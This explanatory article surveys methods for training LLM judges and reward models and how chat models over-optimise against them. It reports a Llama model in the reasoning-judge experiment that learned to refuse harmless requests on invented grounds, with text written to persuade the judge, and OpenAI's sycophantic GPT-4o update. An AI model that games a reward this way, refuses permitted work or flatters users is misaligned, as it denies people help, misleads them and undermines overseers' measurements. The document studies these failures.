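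The judge gets the same credit whether it chose an answer for its accuracy or its length. Over many pairs, poor criteria should lead to more wrong verdicts, so the judge should come to rely on them less. But it learns slowly this way which criteria matter, and it will keep a poor criterion that usually predicts the winner in the training data.

The reward also ignores how divided people were. If the label records the majority's choice, a pair that people split 55 to 45 gives the same reward as a unanimous one. Using one randomly chosen person's vote as the label doesn't solve the problem. If 55% of people prefer A and the judge says A with probability q, its average reward is

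0.55q + 0.45(1 − q) = 0.45 + 0.1q

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the judge towards always saying A. Supervised training on the same individual votes instead has an average loss of −0.55 ln q − 0.45 ln(1 − q). This loss is lowest when q is 0.55, so with enough votes, that judge can learn that opinion is divided.

### Learning from people's reasons

People who compare answers often write a sentence or two about their choice, but the reward for a correct verdict doesn't use these comments. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the reasons that came with the human labels in HelpSteer3 in their paper *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*.

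Their method runs one model in two ways. The "student" gets the prompt and the two answers and writes a judgement. The "teacher" is the same model with the person's reason added to its prompt. At each token of the student's judgement, training moves the student's probabilities for the next token towards the teacher's. This trains the student to judge as if its prompt included the reason.

In one example, the student gave no criterion a high probability of coming next in its list. The person's reason was that the better answer "correctly includes" something, and the teacher gave "Correctness" a probability of 97%. In another example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 83% as a criterion for a story, but the person had stressed factually verifiable details. The teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including "Correctness" and "Fidelity".

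Hong and colleagues suspected that the first kind of lesson teaches a particular word and the second a more general idea, so they measured how much the reason narrowed the teacher's choices at each token. They then trained on only the 30% of tokens where it narrowed them least or widened them most. These are the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on two benchmarks not in the training data.

| Test | Reward for correct verdict | Reasons, all tokens | Reasons, selected tokens |
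|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| RewardBench 2, factual accuracy | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| RewardBench 2, staying on topic | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 92.4% | 87.3% | 88.4% |
| Average of the two benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Reasons helped most on chat, accuracy and relevance, where the judge has to decide which quality matters. Rewarding correct verdicts worked better on mathematics and safety in RewardBench 2. Using the reasons at every token didn't raise the average score with this model, but it raised it by 1.6 points with a smaller one.

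Training on only the selected tokens added 2.3 points, while training on randomly chosen tokens did not help. But Hong and colleagues tried four shares of tokens on these same two benchmarks, and 30% scored best. Training on half of the tokens scored only 80.7%. The benchmarks also mostly test whether a judge can find a correct or appropriate answer, so the gains may not carry over to votes on matters of taste.

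### Soft prompts for one group's ratings

A developer can adapt a judge without changing its weights by training a soft prompt, as Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) did in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning*. A language model turns each token of its prompt into a list of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt is a set of extra lists, placed before the real ones, that don't correspond to actual words. Training adjusts only the numbers in these extra lists. Janusko and colleagues used 32 lists, which for Llama 3.1 8B comes to about 131,000 numbers, compared with eight billion in the model.

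The data were chatbot replies to customers of online shops. Three people rated each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The researchers trained the soft prompt on 9,615 replies to predict the average rating, rounded to a whole number, and tested it on 1,941 others. Agreement with the human ratings improved for all four models on all three qualities.

Much of the improvement seems to come from learning how the raters used the scale. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B with a short rubric had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54, much worse than chance. The scale gave harmless replies a 5, and the model had partly reversed it. Reversing its scores would have raised alpha to 0.39. The longer guidelines that the raters had used raised alpha to 0.64, and a soft prompt with the short rubric reached about 0.75. Improving the written instructions is therefore worth trying first, since it needs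 no training data.

With a soft prompt, Qwen 3.5 9B agreed with the raters more closely than GPT-5.6 Terra did on all three qualities. But Terra had only the short rubric, so the comparison may understate how closely it can agree with them.

### Training on the spread of opinion

If several people judged each item, a judge can learn the whole distribution of their answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained models to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between people's answers and the model's probabilities:

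KL = Σ p_i × ln(p_i / q_i)

Here p_i is the share of people who gave answer i, and q_i is the probability the model gives it. Suppose three of five people prefer A and two prefer B. A model that gives A a probability of 99% has a divergence of 1.18. At 80% the divergence is 0.10, and at 60% it is zero. All three models pick A, so they have the same accuracy against the majority label.

Five people are a small sample, so the true split may not be 60 to 40. Chen and colleagues therefore trained the model, for each item, on whichever distribution close to the observed one it currently predicted worst. They also kept a small part of the ordinary loss on the majority label to make training more stable. The table compares their method with training on the majority label alone, using Qwen2.5-7B.

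| Dataset | KL, majority label | KL, spread of opinion | Accuracy, majority label | Accuracy, spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.74 | 0.23 | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| SummEval, ratings of summaries | 0.74 | 0.52 | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| MT-Bench votes | 0.83 | 0.68 | 63.0% | 63.6% |

The trained judges picked the most common answer about as often as before but estimated much more accurately how divided people were. The gain was largest on MNLI, where every item has five labels. On MT-Bench, some pairs have only one vote, which can't show disagreement. Training there on the observed shares without the difficult targets left the divergence at 0.83, so the improvement probably came from making the model less certain in general. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets have a single label per item, which limits where the method is useful.

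### Reading the judge's internal states

A judge's verdict may leave out information that the model has computed. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested this with a probe, a small classifier trained on labels to predict people's choices from the numbers inside a model as it processes a pair. Like the reweighting described earlier, a probe leaves the judge unchanged and fits a new rule to what it already contains.

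On the hard part of LLMBar, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, the verdicts of 50 judges matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time on average, even after the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges reached 84.6%. Always choosing the shorter answer would score about 80%, because the better answers tend to be shorter. But when Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels, so the judges evidently contained some information about quality.

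The benefit of probes nearly disappears on ordinary votes. On Chatbot Arena, the best probes reached 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for verdicts averaged over both answer orders. On HH-RLHF, the probes did slightly worse than the averaged verdicts. Across eight benchmarks, probes improved most over the raw verdicts where answer length alone predicted the label well, so a developer can check how well length predicts the labels before building a probe.

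Mukherjee and Sitaram also compared a probe with retraining all the weights of a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model on the same 3,349 labels. The unchanged judge scored 70.0%, the retrained one 65.9% and the probe 75.3%. Retraining improved the judge slightly on most of the data but lowered its accuracy on safety questions from 71.6% to 56.9%. They used one standard retraining recipe without adjusting it. In another comparison, with equal numbers of labels, LoRA, a lighter method, raised average accuracy from 55% to 72%, while probes reached 63%.

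### Do trained judges work on unfamiliar data?

The main evidence against training a judge comes from *On the Limitations of Fine-tuned Judge Models for LLM Evaluation*. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four open judges, each of which had done well on its own test set, on one another's test sets. On the kind of data Prometheus was trained on, which involved scoring single answers, it did better than GPT-4, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.74. But when it compared pairs of answers from two of the other judges' test sets, it was right on 54% of pairs in the first and 45% in the second. GPT-4 was right on 85% and 74%, though it had supplied the labels for the first set.

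On the hard parts of LLMBar, the four judges picked the better answer between 17% and 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. Instructions had also lost much of their effect on the judges. Auto-J, one of the four, detected invented facts about equally well whether its prompt asked about them or used its usual general wording. Huang and colleagues conclude that training had turned these chat models into classifiers for one task.

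Those judges were small models from 2023, and later work reports better results. Hong and colleagues report scores only on benchmarks outside the training data, and their best judge averaged 82.5%, close to Claude Sonnet 4's 84.5%. The soft prompts for toxicity, trained only on shop conversations, also improved agreement with people on ToxiGen, a set of short texts about social groups, but the best had an alpha of only 0.62 there.

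In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tried to teach the general habits that the earlier judges lacked. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on verdicts with an explicit rubric in each prompt. They then used DPO to make it less sensitive to order, length and formatting, and reinforcement learning to reward it for reaching the same conclusion when scoring answers separately as when comparing them. On PandaLM's human-labelled test set, agreement rose from 69.6% to 76.8%. Leaving out any stage lowered agreement by one to three points. The judge also improved on the team's own benchmark, but that benchmark came from the same process as the training data, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how the judge would perform on unfamiliar tasks.

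Trained judges can now work beyond their own test sets. But most of these tests changed the questions and kept the same kind of task, and training can still damage an ability nobody meant to change, as it did in the retrained Mistral judge. Ai and colleagues tested their LLMAdBench judge only on more comparisons of the same kind, so there is no evidence on whether it works on other tasks or whether training damaged its other abilities.

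### Choosing a method

The right method depends first on which labels are available. With a few hundred choices, reweighting or a probe is a sensible start. With several thousand, LoRA or a soft prompt becomes practical. Written reasons are worth keeping if annotators already provide them, and collecting several votes per item makes it possible to learn where people disagree. The developer should hold out whole conversations for testing, along with some data from another source.

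The right method also depends on how often the task will change. Soft prompts and probes are easy to refit when raters get new guidelines, but each works with only one model and must be refitted when the developer replaces that model. If the judge will face many different tasks, a general model with good instructions may be safer than one trained heavily on a single task.

The developer also has to decide whose preferences the judge should learn. In LLMAdBench, people preferred unmarked advertisements late in the answer but said they were more likely to click on those at the end. A judge trained on their answers about clicking would suit advertisers, while one trained on their overall preferences would suit readers, at least those who resemble the students and researchers who took part.

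## What happens when a trained judge supplies the reward

Developers often train a judge so they can use its scores as the reward when training a chat model. The tests described so far measure a judge on a fixed set of answers, which people or other models wrote without aiming for a high score from it. During reinforcement learning, the chat model keeps changing to produce more of the answers that the judge scores highly. A kind of answer that the judge overrates may be too rare in the test set to affect the result, but training can make it common.

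### Choosing the best of many answers

The problem appears even without training, if someone has a chat model write many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In this invented example, the judge makes only one kind of mistake.

| Answer | Share of all answers | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 8 | 8 |
| Ordinary | 49% | 5 | 5 |
| Bad but impressive | 1% | 2 | 10 |

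On random pairs of answers that differ in quality, the judge picks the better one 96% of the time. But the more answers it chooses from, the more likely they are to include a bad one that the judge rates highest.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a bad answer wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4% | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 15% | 8.3 | 7.1 |
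| 64 | 47% | 8.9 | 5.2 |
| 256 | 92% | 9.8 | 2.5 |

Choosing from four answers improves quality, but choosing from 256 gives a much worse result than taking the first answer, even though the scores keep rising.

Reinforcement learning can do the same. Under the formula for its ideal outcome, the share of bad answers would rise from 1% to 12% if the penalty β were 1, and to 52% if β were 0.5. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which the least acceptable of three answers starts with a probability of 2% but earns the highest reward.

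### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Over-optimisation means pursuing a score so hard that true quality falls. Measuring it directly would take many human judgements, because people would have to grade answers at every stage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90% of them. They then optimised a chat model against each small reward model and had the InstructGPT reward model grade the results.

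The InstructGPT reward model's scores rose at first and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised chat model and the original, a measure of how far it has moved. The InstructGPT reward model's score, R, followed these curves:

choosing the best of n answers: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × ln d)

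The constant a reflects the early gains, and b reflects the later losses. In best-of-n selection, the score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers worked out this curve from choices among up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more labels led to better results and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labelled pairs, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Adding a penalty for straying from the original chat model had much the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

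Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in its training data, for example, the model may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Random error in the scores does not explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus unrelated noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Half of any gain in the score is then real, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

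Dropping the separate reward model does not prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve describing it in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

### Judges that reason before they score

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a design like Gao's to test whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to exploit. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b took the place of people and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores. Some judges gave a score at once. Others first learned to copy gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, then were trained with reinforcement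 learning that rewarded accurate scores.

Each judge then supplied the reward for training three small chat models, from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, for up to 1,200 steps. Throughout training, gpt-oss-120b graded the chat models' answers to 1,000 new prompts. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how gpt-oss-120b graded the chat models trained on its rewards.

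| Judge | Agreement on the fixed test | gpt-oss-120b's grades during training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.89 | Kept rising |

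The fixed test did not predict these differences. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five, yet the chat models trained on its scores ended up with poor grades. Nearly all the chat models eventually received close to the maximum score from the judge that trained them, regardless of how gpt-oss-120b graded their answers. Among the judges without reasoning, larger ones delayed the fall in grades and led to a higher peak, but none prevented the fall. A penalty for straying from the original model did not prevent it either. Grades also fell, though less steeply, when a judge with copied reasoning had only 1.7 billion parameters.

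With the successful judges, the grades rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read about 100 answers by the Llama model to find out why. It had learned to decline harmless requests on invented grounds and to add text meant to persuade a judge that declining was right. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful and got no essay. The researchers rewrote gpt-oss-120b's instructions several times to warn against such answers, but it kept giving them high grades.

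The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On Arena-Hard's creative writing questions, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama model scored 89.6%, above Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and just below OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's other hard questions. The other two chat models scored lower than Llama. But when the researchers trained Llama with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard questions, again by exploiting the judge.

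The rising grades therefore do not show that the chat models improved. A judge that copied gpt-oss-120b's reasoning probably picked up its weaknesses too, so answers that exploited the judge also exploited gpt-oss-120b. The other judges had weaknesses that gpt-oss-120b did not share, so the grades it gave fell and revealed the problem. The study measured success by a model's grades rather than people's ratings, but few people who ask for an essay would give a refusal nearly full marks.

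*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) later ranked the two kinds of judge the other way round. The study trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which got more votes. This model matched 79% of the votes in a test set and then served as the standard for smaller judges. At every size, judges that reasoned agreed with the standard more often than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight comparisons, the standard gave higher peak ratings to the chat models trained by the judges that answered at once. Their average lead over all eight was 126 Elo points, which normally corresponds to winning about 67% of direct comparisons. In a separate test, one reasoning judge supplied better rewards partway through its training, at 79.2% accuracy, than later, at 82.3%.

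The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the story experiment learned by reinforcement learning alone, without examples of reasoning to copy, and judges trained that way also failed in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The judge used as the standard for the stories also answered without reasoning first, so it may have shared preferences with the judges that did the same. When Raychev and colleagues had a larger Qwen3 model compare the best stories from two of the settings, it chose those produced with the non-reasoning judges in 42 of 80 cases, too small a margin to show a preference. Stories could also get high ratings despite a lack of variety. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated chat model's stories opened with the same line. Neither study shows which kind of judge would produce chat models that people prefer.

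### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People's own feedback can also be a poor reward. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

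OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company did not say how much each change contributed.

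An invented example shows how a change in weights could do this. A user describes a poor business plan. An honest reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 70% of the reward and approval for 30%, the honest reply gets the higher reward, 0.78 to 0.62. If the main signal counts for only 40%, the flattering reply does, 0.74 to 0.66, although both signals are as accurate as before.

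Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. Both gave good results, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. The trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage patterns, so it measured much the same approval that the new signal had rewarded, and could hardly show that rewarding this approval was a mistake. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results from users were positive. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the figures look good.

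Users usually rate an answer soon after reading it, before they have acted on it. Someone may enjoy hearing that a business plan is brilliant and lose money on it a year later. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Gao and colleagues measured a different problem. In their experiment, the small reward models failed to predict the labels for new kinds of answers. For GPT-4o, even a reward model that predicted every thumbs-up would have rewarded flattery whenever users liked it. Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out this gap between the answers people choose and what they actually want.

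### Can test scores predict the outcome?

Accuracy on a fixed test counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes do far more harm in training than others. Suppose the judge in the first example gave the bad answers a 7 instead of a 10. Its accuracy would rise only from 96% to 98%, because it would still rank bad answers above ordinary ones. But good answers would outscore bad ones, so choosing from 256 answers would give an average quality of 8.0 instead of 2.5. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that account for the harm each mistake would do in training. They usually predict a chat model's later performance better than plain accuracy does, but the relationship can still be weak.

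In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct test against people's choices. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains the 16,000 Chatbot Arena votes on which the Skywork reward models were later tested, along with questions whose answers a program can check. They had nine leading reward models each score 16 answers by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For each reward model, they then trained a copy of Llama with DPO, using the answers that the reward model scored highest as the preferred ones. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models and some unaltered ones.

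Five of the nine reward models raised Llama's rating, by 11 to 38 points. The other four left it lower by less than the margin of error. Even a 38-point gain means winning only about 55% of comparisons with the original Llama.

A reward model's accuracy on the existing Arena votes predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77, or up to 0.80 when only its weaker categories, such as coding or hard prompts, were counted. Frick and colleagues suggest that a chat model can exploit a weakness in any one area. How well a reward model ranked whole systems had almost no relation to the ratings, so a measure that works for choosing a judge to compare finished systems may be useless for choosing one to supply rewards. Scores on the original RewardBench even correlated negatively with the ratings.

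With only nine reward models, the true correlation behind the 0.77 could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also tried many measures and reported which did best, and the winner of such a comparison tends to look better than it is. DPO was a fairly gentle test too, because all the training answers came from the original Llama and the chat model never wrote new ones to raise its score from the reward model. Both the benchmark and the outcome consisted of votes cast just after reading, so a reward model that rewarded flattery could do well on both.

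RewardBench 2 mainly tests whether reward models can pick a correct or appropriate answer. Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers that one chat model gave to each question on seven tests, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they chose.

The benchmark predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. In the experiment with 17 reward models mentioned earlier, the chat model started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Low benchmark scores gave a rough warning of poor results. But suitable reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the chat model to about the level of the DPO version, so choosing the highest scorer among them had little benefit. Besides the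 failures with mismatched starting models already described, high scores were misleading when the reward model had learned from different kinds of prompts from those used in the reinforcement learning. A fixed test probably predicts the results of choosing among 16 answers so much better because choosing leaves the chat model as it was, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes.

A judge's written reasons may reveal problems that its accuracy does not. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter chat model separately with two reasoning judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose scores on three benchmarks differed by less than one point. The chat model kept improving on tests of mathematics, science, coding and conversation with Qwen3-14B, but its performance collapsed with RRM-32B, although the reward kept rising.

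The researchers then checked the reasons the judges gave for their correct verdicts. In one illustration, a user whose presentation has gone badly gets a kind reply and a clinical one. A judge correctly prefers the kind reply, but only because it has bullet points. A chat model trained on such verdicts may learn to write bullet points instead of being kind. On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match a reference explanation, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

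Across the judges used for training, plain accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the chat models' later performance, depending on the benchmark. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons also matched raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. That comparison is somewhat unfair to plain accuracy, because there were only a few judges and all of them scored between about 73% and 76% on HelpSteer3, so their accuracy varied little. The stricter measure also depends on one model's judgments, since Gemini 3 Pro both prepared the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched. But the researchers also trained judges to get both the verdict and the reasons right, and chat models trained by these judges averaged about two points more than those trained by judges rewarded for the verdict alone.

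A fixed test can't include answers the chat model hasn't yet learned to write, so developers can pause during training, ask people to compare the model's latest answers, and update the reward model before continuing. Gao and colleagues calculated from their curve for reinforcement learning that dividing the training into k such rounds would raise the final score by b × d × ln k, on assumptions they had not tested. The new comparisons would correct a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers, but they would not have corrected GPT-4o's flattery if they had again recorded only which answers users liked at the time.
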